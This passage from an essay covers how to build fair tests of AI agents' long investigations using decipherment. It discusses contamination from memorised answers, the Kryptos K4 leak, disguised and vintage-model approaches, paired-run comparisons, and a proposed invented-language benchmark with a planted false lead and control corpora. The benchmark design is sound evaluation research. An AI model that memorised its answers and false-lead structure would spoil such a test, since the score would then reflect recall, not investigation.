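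Prior knowledge of which method worked can also spoil the test. Ventris took about three years to accept Kober's argument from word endings. A model trained on accounts of Linear B's decipherment could start with word endings on any similar script and skip those years. The hints in *Visual Cipher Bench* also revealed the method.

Finally, the tester may reveal that a solution exists, or which language the text is in. Naming the language removes nearly all of the work, even though it provides little information. If a hundred languages are equally likely, naming the right one provides log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, while matching 89 signs with 89 known sounds is a choice of log₂(89!), or about 450 bits. But without the hint, an investigator has to repeat the work on the sounds for each language, and would need about 50 attempts on average to reach the right one. The hint also removes most of the false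 leads that make the problem a test of long investigation. Knowing only that a solution exists helps too, because the agent never has to ask whether the evidence is too thin to support any reading.

The easiest remedy would be to tell a modern model to behave as if it were 1950. *Time Machine Experiments*, a 2026 paper on historically bounded models, warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model could avoid the word "Greek" and still go straight to the place names that led Ventris to Greek.

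### What each remedy blocks and what it costs

| Remedy | What it blocks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved texts | Remembering the answer or looking it up | Known methods and other people's wrong readings | Often nobody can mark the result, and the text may be unreadable |
| Solved texts with unpublished answers | The same, while the secret holds | Known methods, and the fact that someone succeeded | They are scarce, and each works only until the answer gets out |
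| Real languages under disguised signs | Recognising signs and searching for the text | Known methods, and memorised texts if the model sees through the disguise | The tester has to check the disguise against every new model |
| Invented languages | Remembering or looking up the answer, and any head start in the language | Known methods, and the fact that a solution exists | There are no past human attempts to compare with |
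| Vintage models, trained only on text from before a chosen date | Remembering the answer and later methods | Later facts that slipped into the training text | The models are weak and have few of an agent's skills |

Unsolved texts are easy to find, but a model's failure to solve one is hard to interpret, as with the ciphers still on Tomokiyo's list. Published theories about these texts also contaminate the test. A model trained in 1950 would have read many confident but mistaken claims that the Linear B tablets could not be Greek, and a model today has read many equally confident claims about the Indus script.

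If a text has been solved but the answer is unpublished, testers can mark an AI's work against that answer, but it often doesn't stay unpublished for long. Ventris announced his decipherment a month after he wrote the note that pointed to Greek, so a tester would have had only that month. Running a test can also make the text unsuitable for testing later models, because an AI company may keep the text and the agent's work and train those models on them.

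Invented languages give the tester the most control, since nobody can have read the answer before the tester writes it. Making such a language convincing is a separate problem. Its texts also need a world to refer to, since the name of a real harbour helped Ventris decipher Linear B.

Of the remedies, only a vintage model keeps the agent from already knowing the methods. Prior knowledge of the methods matters less if the human investigators in the comparison had it too. Ventris, for example, took the layout of the grid from Kober. An agent that uses a published method can still forget its own findings or cling to a bad guess, so the test would measure whether it can sustain a long investigation, but not whether it can invent a method.

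### Kryptos: how a sealed answer got out

The artist Jim Sanborn's copper sculpture Kryptos has stood outside CIA headquarters since 1990. It carries four enciphered passages. Codebreakers solved three within a decade, but not the last, a 97-character passage called K4. Sanborn kept the answer and checked people's guesses himself.

In 2025 Sanborn decided to auction the answer. The listing mentioned that his coding charts were in the Smithsonian's collection, so the journalist Richard Byrne photographed the papers there. According to Scientific American, Byrne's colleague Jarett Kobek later noticed taped-together scraps in the photographs that revealed the plaintext. On 3 September the two emailed the full text to Sanborn, who confirmed it.

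RR Auction's *Kryptos K4* (2025) describes the find differently, as five pages of scrambled text rather than the original plaintext, and says Sanborn had donated them by accident about two years earlier. The auction house was selling the secret, so it had a reason to play down the discovery. Either way, two people had obtained the answer without breaking the cipher. Kobek agreed, in remarks quoted by IFLScience's *Sleuths Uncover Hidden Message In CIA's Mysterious Kryptos Sculpture After 35 Years*, that there was "no way on Earth that this is a cryptographic solve".

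The Smithsonian sealed the papers until 2075, and Kobek and Byrne said they would not publish the text. RR Auction's *Jim Sanborn’s Complete Kryptos Archive Sells for $962,500 at Auction* (2025) reports that the auction house changed the lot from the secret of K4 to Sanborn's whole Kryptos archive, which sold in November for $962,500.

The buyer was Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. WIRED's *Crypto Guys Bought the Answer to the CIA’s Mysterious Kryptos Sculpture* (2026) describes how Paradigm's staff visited Sanborn in March and had him type the answer into a laptop. Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* explains the rest of the procedure. A program turned the text into a *hash*, a fixed-length string from which nobody can practically recover the text. Google's cloud service combined the hash with a secret key to produce a second string, and Paradigm wiped the laptop. A guess goes through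 the same steps and is correct if it produces the same final string. Paradigm also has the answers in sealed envelopes, which its staff say they have not opened.

The secret key matters because anyone who obtained a plain hash could test billions of guesses on their own computer. Using a key means every guess has to go through Paradigm's website, where each one costs $1, down from the $50 Sanborn charged.

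A tester could use the same system to hold an answer that even the tester has not seen. But it doesn't allow partial credit, because one wrong letter produces a completely different hash. It therefore suits a short message with one exact wording, but would not have suited Linear B, where some of the first published sign values later needed minor changes.

Matching a hash also doesn't show how someone got the answer. Kobek and Byrne could presumably pass Paradigm's check. As the Kryptos researcher Elonka Dunin said, "If they don't have the method, it's not solved" (quoted by RR Auction, 2025). A tester who wants evidence of an investigation therefore needs the agent's dated record as well as its answer. A second text would also help. Sanborn wrote another 97-character puzzle, K5, which he says will become solvable once someone has solved K4, and Paradigm plans to publish the K5 ciphertext.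 Someone who had only copied K4's plaintext from an archive would still have to work out the method to read K5.

AI has produced many wrong answers to K4. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reports that Sanborn was receiving far more submissions than before, from people who were "totally convinced" that chatbots such as Grok 3 had cracked the cipher. When Paradigm opened its site in June 2026, it said that AI-assisted attempts had surged but none had succeeded. It suggested that solvers had no way to tell whether their tools were improving, and set ten practice puzzles with a $1,000 prize for each. In October Paradigm still listed K4 as unsolved.

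These failures are weak evidence about what AI can do, because only a few people know how K4 works. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, 97 letters of English provide about 310 bits. If the method allows more than 310 bits of freedom, the ciphertext alone can't determine the answer, however good the solver is. Sanborn has released cribs, including BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, that reveal 24 of the 97 letters. These narrow the search but may not be enough to determine the rest.

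### Disguising a real language

Disguising material that already has an answer looks like a simpler way to reuse it. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used disguise for a different purpose, to test how well models learn an unfamiliar language from a word list and a few examples. It covered ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese, and consistently replaced each letter with another from the same script. Vowels replaced only vowels and consonants only consonants, so the words still looked pronounceable. Each language also got a new name. Spanish became Serra, which the prompt introduced as "a newly discovered Romance language".

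A disguise like this preserves grammar and word order, and the tester can reverse it to mark the results. The disguise works only if the model doesn't recognise the underlying language, so Bafna and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 could. They gave it 150 passages in five of the disguised languages, along with word meanings and sample translations, and told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, decipher the passage and then translate it.

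GPT-5.1 failed to break the disguise. It often recognised Polish, but it consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. Its deciphered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the original. Its English translations scored 36 on a measure of shared letter sequences, compared with 42 when it translated directly from the same materials without trying to decipher the text, and 61 when the languages were undisguised. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the disguise was secure in their setup, but add that a model with suitable training, more specific instructions and enough text might break it.

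The prompts contain enough information to break the cipher, so the protection came from GPT-5.1's limitations. The cipher replaces vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, which makes the key smaller. For an alphabet of 21 consonants and 5 vowels, the key is log₂(21!) + log₂(5!), or about 72 bits, compared with 88 for an unrestricted substitution. Given the redundancy of English, 23 letters should be enough to determine the key, and the test passages were whole paragraphs.

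The word lists are even more helpful. One prompt for Serra includes these entries:

```
golñífó   brother, sibling
dofil     come, arrive
difó      came, wine
```

An agent that knows Serra is a Romance language might try the Spanish for "brother", *hermano*, which has seven different letters, like *golñífó*. Substituting those letters turns *dofil* into *?en?r*, which must be *venir*, "to come". That gives two more letters, which turn *difó* into *vino*. In Spanish, *vino* means both "came" and "wine", the two meanings listed for *difó*.

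Agents that run code can now do much more than this. Those that deciphered Urquhart's prayers and the 1941 Enigma message had no word list and faced harder ciphers. A disguise that defeated GPT-5.1 may therefore last only minutes against a current agent. A tester would have to repeat the check with every new model, giving it the same tools and time as in the real test. Even then, if the model failed to see through the disguise, that wouldn't prove another attempt would fail.

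In a decipherment test, the agent is supposed to break the cipher, but it might do so by remembering the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a tester renumbers the Linear B signs, so that 08-73-30-12 becomes 51-17-64-29. An agent might still suspect that the script is Linear B from its roughly 89 signs, its lists of goods with totals, and its drawings of tripods and horses. It could then match the repeated sequences with tablets it remembers and recover the whole table of signs without analysing any grammar. To prevent this, the tester needs a text the agent hasn't read, as well as signs it hasn't seen.

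Proper names are another difficulty. Bafna and colleagues always gave the model a list of disguised names, because a reader can usually recognise names even in an unknown language. A decipherment test can't supply such a list, because identifying the place names Amnisos and Knossos was Ventris's breakthrough. Leaving real place names in the text may reveal its origin, but removing them deprives the agent of its best clue.

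### Models that stop before the answer

Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and limit what the solver has read, using vintage models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the best-known one, Talkie, in *Introducing talkie* (April 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

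In a test on Linear B, Talkie would lack the answer and would probably also hold the false assumption that Ventris had to overcome, because English books of the 1920s gave much space to Evans's view that Minoan Crete was not Greek. A tester can't easily make a modern model actually hold such an assumption. Talkie's cutoff also predates the decipherment of the Maya script and the Zodiac ciphers, so testers could use it for those cases too.

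Its abilities are far too limited for that, however. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared it with other models on multiple-choice questions in school science:

| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
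| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from the questions, which may assume later knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 perspective roughly halved Talkie's disadvantage. They suspect that bad scans cause much of the rest. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026) reports that training on text from ordinary text recognition gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing, although simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

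Levine and colleagues also tested whether models like Talkie could write Python after seeing a few examples. Every correct program was one line long or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that enciphers a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and it wrote the deciphering function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but writing an Enigma simulator is much harder. Talkie's conversational version struggles even with the fill-in-the-blank questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. Recent reasoning models get more than 90% of these right.

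### Facts from after the cutoff

Later knowledge also got into Talkie. When asked about 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. The Decoder reports that facts about the Second World War and the United Nations also got past the filter. Later knowledge can get in when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960, a library catalogues a book under the wrong year, or an editor adds footnotes. It can also get in through conversation training, because Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers.

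Researchers look for such leaks by measuring surprise, or how improbable the model rates a description of an event. They convert the probabilities the model gives to the words into bits and divide by the length of the text. Luo and colleagues did this for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Vintage models had higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat.

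This check shows only that a cutoff holds on average. One modern footnote saying that the Knossos tablets turned out to be Greek could spoil a test on Linear B without moving the average. A tester could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to "the tablets are in Greek" and "the tablets are in Etruscan", then repeat the comparison for undeciphered scripts. An unusually high probability for Greek would be a warning, although the model could also have learned it from speculation before 1931.

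### Why an earlier cutoff is not enough

A larger model might overcome some of Talkie's weaknesses. In April, Talkie's developers hoped to release one that summer at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. The larger model doesn't seem to have been released. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. In October, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a vintage model for Classical Chinese, listed Talkie among existing vintage models but no successor to it.

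The tester could also use a model with a cutoff closer to 1952. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. But even training data that included everything published through 1951 would contain little of the Linear B texts, because the two main editions came out only in 1951 and 1952. The tester would have to supply the texts during the test, which is fair, since Ventris also worked from new editions.

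The inscriptions might not fit in a vintage model's context window. TypewriterLM, the vintage model built by Luo and colleagues, can take in 8,192 tokens. Even at only ten tokens each, the 2,400 or so inscriptions on which Kober and Bennett exchanged material would take up about three times that much. The model would need to store its findings in files, search those files, and use programs to count signs.

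Nobody in 1951 wrote about doing such things with a language model, so a model has to learn these skills from modern examples, which can also teach it modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues kept modern knowledge out of their model's conversational training by allowing only answers built from the words of documents written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. A model can learn to answer questions under that rule, but not to run Python. A tester could have a modern model write programs at a vintage model's request, but the modern model's training would include the fact that the tablets are in Greek, and the programs it suggests or the results it points out might reveal this. A fixed set of tools for counting and sorting signs would be safer, if a vintage model could learn to use them.

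## Which skills does a decipherment task isolate?

If a vintage model failed to read the Linear B tablets, it might have reasoned badly, or it might have reasoned well but been unable to search its own notes. Successes can be just as hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra both transcribed the letter to Marshal Marmont and found its key, and The News International points out that different specialists normally do these two tasks. The solved letter doesn't show which part was difficult, or whether the model had to sustain a single line of investigation over the six hours of work.

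### Eight skills and their rival explanations

Decipherment draws on at least eight skills. Something else could explain a good or bad result on each of them, and a tester can often check this by running the same problem twice with one thing changed:

| Part of the work | What else could explain the result | Pair of runs that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the signs | Eyesight, or a poor photograph | Photographs; a correct transcription |
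| Building the sign list | Having seen the script before | No sign list; a ready one |
| Finding patterns | Skill at writing code that counts things | The agent's own code; ready-made counts |
| Proposing explanations | Knowledge of dead languages | No reference books; a grammar and dictionary of the language |
| Running searches | The quality of the solver program | No solver; a ready one |
| Keeping records | A memory so large that the agent needs no notes | Notes saved; notes deleted |
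| Dropping wrong ideas | A lucky first guess | The agent's own first guess; a false one from the tester |
| Judging when to stop | Encouragement from the prompt or the harness | Free to stop; told to continue |

A solver that misreads signs can easily seem to be bad at codebreaking. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* describes a 2026 experiment in which transcription errors were the main difficulty for a cipher-solving network. Many of its mistakes came from misjudging which symbols were faulty, and it mostly deciphered the other symbols correctly.

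Knowledge of a language can also be mistaken for investigative skill. Hiru News reports that the team that deciphered a letter to the Swedish chancellor Oxenstierna needed trial and error and Michelle Waldispühl's knowledge of old German as well as the machine's output. An agent that already knew old German could have done without her help and still not been a better investigator.

A final answer is even weaker evidence of whether the agent drops wrong ideas. *CREBench* (2026) asks agents to analyse compiled programs that contain ciphers, and human experts read six of the agents' transcripts closely. When two ciphers had a similar structure, an agent might quickly settle on one and check it repeatedly, while experts tend to keep several candidates open. Agents also kept trying to name a cipher when they already had enough information to decipher the message without the name. Six transcripts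 are too few to show how common these behaviours are, but testers should look for them.

An agent that stops early can look less skilled than it is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs of seven models on research-engineering tasks. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically with about two-thirds of its time left. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the bottom two for progress per hour allotted, but in the top two for progress per hour worked.

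People can also supply the persistence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces prompts that Anthropic's researchers wrote while Claude Mythos looked for flaws in two cryptographic systems. In one, a researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and in others the researchers refuse to let the model change its target. If a tester encourages an agent like this, the result partly measures the tester's persistence.

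### Removing one thing at a time

Paired runs have already shown that AI systems can seem better at analysing ciphers than they are. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, asked three AI systems which of seven modern methods had produced an encrypted file. The systems were right 71.7% of the time when they could see descriptive details such as the file name, which might name the cipher, and 30.8% of the time with only the encrypted data. Guessing would have given 14.3%, so most of their apparent skill came from the descriptive details. A conventional statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, reached 69.2% on a larger collection, which suggests that the encrypted data contained clues the AI systems missed.

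Other studies show that an agent can use a resource heavily without needing it. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives agents advanced mathematics to translate into a form that a computer can check. When given the textbook, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash consulted it in more than 93% of runs. Yet Opus solved 204 of the 341 problems with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. A transcript in which an agent keeps opening its notes is therefore poor evidence that the notes help. To find out whether they do, the tester has to run the agent without them as well.

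Saved notes can even lower an agent's success rate. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), agents that write robot-control programs could save code and written advice for later tasks. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with nothing saved, 42.4% with its own saved material and 60.6% with another model's. Across all models and groups of tasks, saved material added an average of 12 points where a model would otherwise have scored between 30% and 80%. It added only 3 points where the model would have scored lower, and 0.9 where it would have scored higher. A test of record-keeping therefore needs problems of medium difficulty. It should also swap notes between agents, because an agent may keep bad notes but make good use of another agent's.

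The cryptographer Matthew Green's Decipher toolkit raises a similar problem, because it combines a language model with solver programs. Suppose such a combination solves 60 of 100 ciphers, while the solver alone, with its standard settings, solves 50. The ten extra solutions could come from the model's judgement in choosing searches, or simply from running more searches. If a short script that ran the solver on every likely language and cipher type in turn solved 58, the model's judgement would account for only two solutions. *LEGION* (2026), which tests how well agents investigate attacks on a company's computers, includes a comparison of this kind. Its agents did significantly better than fixed playbooks, which suggests that the work required more than following a routine.

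A tester can't always study the solver and the hints separately, because one may change the effect of the other. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) tested five models on cryptography puzzles with and without hints, and with and without tools. Hints usually helped models that couldn't run code. When models could run code, hints still helped GPT-4.1 but tended to make the smaller models worse. A tester who tried hints only without tools would have missed this harm to the smaller models.

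Tools can mislead stronger agents too. In *MADE* (2026), which tests agents on discovering new materials, the agent did better after the testers removed a program that scored its candidates. A cipher solver could mislead an agent in the same way. For example, the crude model of English scored REET ANNA above MEET ANNA.

The tester can also remove evidence. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes single examples from self-contained language puzzles and records which questions become unanswerable. In Linear B, a tester could delete every tablet that mentions Amnisos or Knossos. If an agent still identified the language as Greek just as quickly, it probably wasn't relying on the place names, even if it wrote in its notes that it was.

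### One long attempt against many short ones

None of these pairs shows whether a problem needs a long investigation. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) credits searching and testing with solving Urquhart's cipher. If a problem needs only that searching and testing, many agents working briefly and separately should do as well as one agent working for a long time.

To find out, a tester could give one agent 100 hours and ten fresh agents ten hours each, with no communication between them. If each short attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of the ten succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Suppose the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The ten short attempts match it if *p* is 3.5%. Their combined chance rises to 40% if *p* is 5% and falls to 18% if *p* is 2%.

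Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a formula for comparing attempts of any length. An attempt that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* has the value

```
−ln(1 − p) / c
```

and with a large budget it is best to repeat whichever kind of attempt has the highest value. Dong and Shigida spent up to $2 on each of 216 programming-contest problems, in one agent run, in three shorter runs, or in repeated single answers without tools. Repeated single answers solved the most problems at any given cost. A contest solution fits into one answer, so there is little for a longer run to build on.

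On longer tasks the results are mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a 2024 comparison of agents and human experts on AI research tasks, which found that the best number of independent attempts depended on the agent. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks of speeding up AI software, comparing one run of 12 or 24 hours with four independent runs, each a quarter as long. The best of the four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's score on tasks that involved a single operation, 96.9% on components made of several interacting parts, and 77.3% on complete systems. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did so on only three.

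The robot experiments suggest an explanation. They compared one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On the hardest group of tasks, the long session lasted two hours and the short ones 40 minutes each. GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success on these tasks after 21 minutes, and the best of its three short sessions beat the long one by 1.6 points. Kimi K3 needed nearly an hour and a half for its first success, so its short sessions usually ended too soon. It handed in a program in only 10% of them, compared with 68% of the long ones.

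A long run's success over short runs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The agent that broke the MVUEH message had to write its own software before it could test its crib. A run that ended before the software was ready would fail even if the problem needed no memory of earlier ideas. A tester could rule this out by trying short runs of several lengths and supplying the software to each.

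The tester also has to set the length of each run instead of letting the agent choose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that among runs of the same agent and model, those that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of +0.55. But an agent may continue because its search is already going well, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra work caused the higher score.

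### What a long run carries forward

Adding a chain of short runs, in which each agent receives the previous one's files and notes, would show what the long run gains from its past work:

| One long run | Separate short runs | Chain of short runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeed | Succeeds | The task rewards repeated tries |
| Succeeds | Fail | Succeeds | The task needs accumulated work, and the notes preserve it |
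| Succeeds | Fail | Fails | The notes leave out something the long run remembered |
| Fails | Fail | Succeeds | The long run gets stuck, and a fresh start helps |

Existing studies seem to disagree about whether agents benefit from starting over. When Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded runs, replacing a working run with a new one after 10% of the budget lowered the score by 5 to 6 points. On one of their two benchmarks, continuing still scored 6.2 points higher than restarting after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that agents in long sessions made ever smaller changes. After a reset, the typical change was 40 lines of code, compared with 6 when the same session continued.

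The two results are compatible because the resets differed. The replayed runs lost all their work, whereas the agents in the other study lost only the conversation and kept their best program. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, likewise found that clearing an agent's working state helped when the state was poor and hurt when it was good. A decipherer might similarly benefit from forgetting a month of arguments that the language is Etruscan while keeping the grid of signs.

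Agents can also build on one another's work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let teams of ten agents share a forum while working on the same problem. On a machine-learning task, a team averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. On a hard mathematical proof, the best of ten teams scored 54.8, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0. Each comparison used the same number of agents for the same time, so the difference had to come from what the team members shared. Kober and Bennett gained similarly from exchanging inscriptions. A problem that needs a long chain of findings may therefore not need one investigator to hold them all.

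In the same study, doubling an agent's time on the machine-learning task from six to twelve hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. The standard deviation between agents was 11.8 points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the better of two attempts would average about 6.7 points more than a single attempt. Starting a second agent would therefore have been a much better use of the extra six hours than letting the first one continue.

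These studies all had an automatic scorer that could pick out the best attempt. For a lost script, ten short runs might produce ten different readings, with no way to tell which is right. If the tester picks the right one by looking at the hidden answer, the short runs get help that the long run didn't have. A fair comparison would count only one reading from the ten short runs, chosen without the answer. This hardly matters for a ciphertext much longer than its unicity distance, because only one reading is likely to make sense.

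"Equal cost" also needs a definition. The robot experiments matched working time but not the amount of text the models processed. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a team of agents outperformed a single agent at equal time, but at equal cost the single agent was ahead early on.

Short runs would probably have been enough to solve Urquhart's couplet and the 1918 radio message. It is less clear whether they would have been enough for MVUEH. Linear B would be much harder to split into short runs, because Ventris's guess about Amnisos depended on a grid that had taken years to build.

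### Would success carry over to other investigations?

Decipherment skills may transfer to other investigations because scientists, auditors and detectives also have to pursue a theory for weeks, record what they have ruled out and notice when new evidence contradicts it. A fixed set of texts lets a tester observe these habits without the cost of a laboratory or the privacy problems of a real criminal case. Codebreakers also face some deception, such as the disguised spaces in the Copiale cipher.

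Scientists decide what evidence to create, while decipherers work with a fixed corpus. A decipherment task therefore doesn't test this skill, which agents in the six-day research runs were poor at. An agent could be excellent at decipherment and still waste a laboratory's money on poorly chosen experiments. An agent could also be good at science but poor at decipherment, because a good experiment can reveal a mistake within days, while a decipherer may wait months for a contradiction.

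People under criminal investigation or audit can respond by destroying records or inventing alibis, whereas Urquhart couldn't change his cipher when an agent came close to solving it. The investigator also has to judge whether statements are true. Oranchak and colleagues needed to show only that the Zodiac wrote THAT WASNT ME ON THE TV SHOW, but a detective would have to find out whether that was true. An auditor may also be right to find nothing, with no readable message to confirm the result. Breen's most important condition for using AI on historical problems is a clear way to prove or disprove the answer, which many investigations lack.

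There is some evidence that results carry over poorly even between similar tasks. Three of the *Infrathon* tasks involved components for running AI models, and each had a different winner. In the robot experiments, general routines such as grasping worked on new tasks and in a new simulator, but solutions to specific tasks did not. If decipherment is similar, the habit of recording why an idea failed may transfer better than skill at spotting place names.

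A low score is probably more informative than a high one, provided the paired runs rule out trouble reading the images, unfamiliar languages and weak coding as causes. If an agent loses track of what it has ruled out while the evidence stays fixed, it is unlikely to do better when witnesses change their stories. A high score doesn't show whether the agent can choose experiments or detect lies. Running the same agents on decipherment, on laboratory problems and on a test such as *LEGION* would show whether the rankings agree. Matching rankings could still mislead, since a generally stronger model may do best on all three for unrelated reasons. The evidence would be more convincing if a change that improved only an agent's record-keeping raised its scores on all three.

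## How could such a test be built and scored?

A test that could detect better record-keeping needs a problem that takes days to solve, an answer that no agent has read, and a dated account of how the agent reached its answer. The design in this section is an illustration, not an existing benchmark, and draws on evidence from past decipherments and from tests of AI agents.

### An invented archive

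The tester invents three languages. The inscriptions are in one that died out long ago. Ilvan descends from it, and Sorran is the unrelated language of a trading people across the water. Every agent gets a short grammar and dictionary for each of Ilvan and Sorran, but no hint about which, if either, is related to the inscriptions. All agents therefore start with the same two languages, whatever real languages they know.

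A test built on an invented language works only if the words are new, because borrowed words would reward an agent for what it already knew. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 21 existing invented languages. When open-weight models translated into English, they averaged 35.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation for languages such as Interlingua, which take their vocabulary from natural languages. They averaged 14.5 for languages whose words were made up from scratch.

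The script has 80 signs, one for each combination of fifteen consonants with five vowels, plus five plain vowels. The tester supplies the signs as numbers, so that skill at recognizing shapes doesn't affect the result. Six of the signs have two handwritten variants, each with its own number, so the agent has to discover that 86 numbers stand for 80 signs. Identifying the correct match between 80 signs and 80 sounds requires about 395 bits of information. 3,000 inscriptions of eight signs each should provide enough, even if each sign in the text adds only a tenth of a bit. The tester should not score signs that occur only once or twice.

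The agent has two kinds of clue to start from. Some words appear beside drawings of goods, and a map gives the later names of twelve towns in Roman letters, much as Ventris knew the name Amnisos from Homer.

An ordinary program, rather than a language model, should write the inscriptions from fixed rules of grammar. In *ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), language models invented about 20 languages at a time and translated ten sentences into each. With the best model, an AI judge found only 54% of the translations consistent with the language's own rules, so an agent could fail on such texts because the texts themselves are inconsistent. These languages also have no writing system. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) describes a method that does generate a writing system, with separate modules for sounds,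 grammar, vocabulary and spelling, and a tester could borrow that structure.

### A false lead that deserves belief

A run lasts six days, and the agent gets 750 inscriptions every 36 hours:

| Hour | Where the inscriptions come from | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A port | Many words for goods resemble Sorran |
| 36 | The same port | Drawings confirm several of those words |
| 72 | Inland towns | Sorran words are rare, and word endings change as they do in Ilvan |
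| 108 | A palace | Longer texts make sense only as an older form of Ilvan |

The scribes at the port had borrowed their trade words from Sorran. An agent could read those words correctly and still wrongly conclude from them that the scribes' language descends from Sorran.

The early evidence should make the wrong theory reasonable. Suppose the first two releases are three times as likely if the language is related to Sorran as they are if it is related to Ilvan. An agent with no initial preference should then give Sorran a probability of 75%. If the inland texts are 100 times as likely under the Ilvan theory, the odds on Sorran become 3 to 100, and its probability should fall to about 3%. The tester should therefore penalise an agent for still believing in Sorran long after hour 72, but not for believing in it at hour 70.

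*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent. Its agents maintain equipment in a simulated world, after an introduction that teaches them that every object works independently at its own rate. This is true of the five objects in the introduction, but elsewhere several objects may really be one hidden individual taking turns. When eleven models had to find this out for themselves, they withdrew the taught rule in their notes in 46.1% of runs on average, but never came up with the idea of hidden individuals. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra didn't come up with it in their makers' own harnesses either. A tester should therefore record separately whether an agent drops Sorran and whether it finds Ilvan.

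Releasing the texts in stages matters because an agent that got all 3,000 inscriptions on the first day might never adopt the false lead. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that early evidence swayed agents' final answers more when they searched for documents themselves. When they received all the evidence at once, its order made little detectable difference.

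It is hard to predict how long agents would hold on to an initial belief. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no sign that models clung to their initial beliefs when choosing experiments, and the first results seemed to overwrite most of those beliefs. Perhaps measurements are harder to explain away than statements. Evidence from inscriptions is easy to explain away, since a strange word ending could always be a scribe's mistake, so I would expect decipherment to be closer to the *DERELAB* result, though pilot runs would be needed to confirm this.

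At each release, the harness also starts a new session, in which the agent keeps its files but not its conversation. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In one type of puzzle, an agent traces contaminated samples through successive outbreaks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 96% of these puzzles when they had five rounds, but only 6% when they had eight rounds and older results disappeared from view, leaving the agent to record what it needed in a notebook. The three extra rounds probably explain part of the drop.

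### Corpora with nothing to read, and corpora that are too easy

One corpus is not enough, because an agent could solve it by luck. Suppose the tester generates 25, of which twenty record a language and five are controls. The controls are corpora of orderly emblems, like SIGIL, with the same kinds of drawings, maps and dictionaries as the others. The right answer for a control is that its inscriptions have no reading. The final report form has to allow that answer, an option Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not have. An agent can't prove that a set of signs records no language, so it passes a control if it gives a low probability that the signs record a language and offers no translation. An agent that always answers "no reading" would pass all five controls but fail the other twenty corpora.

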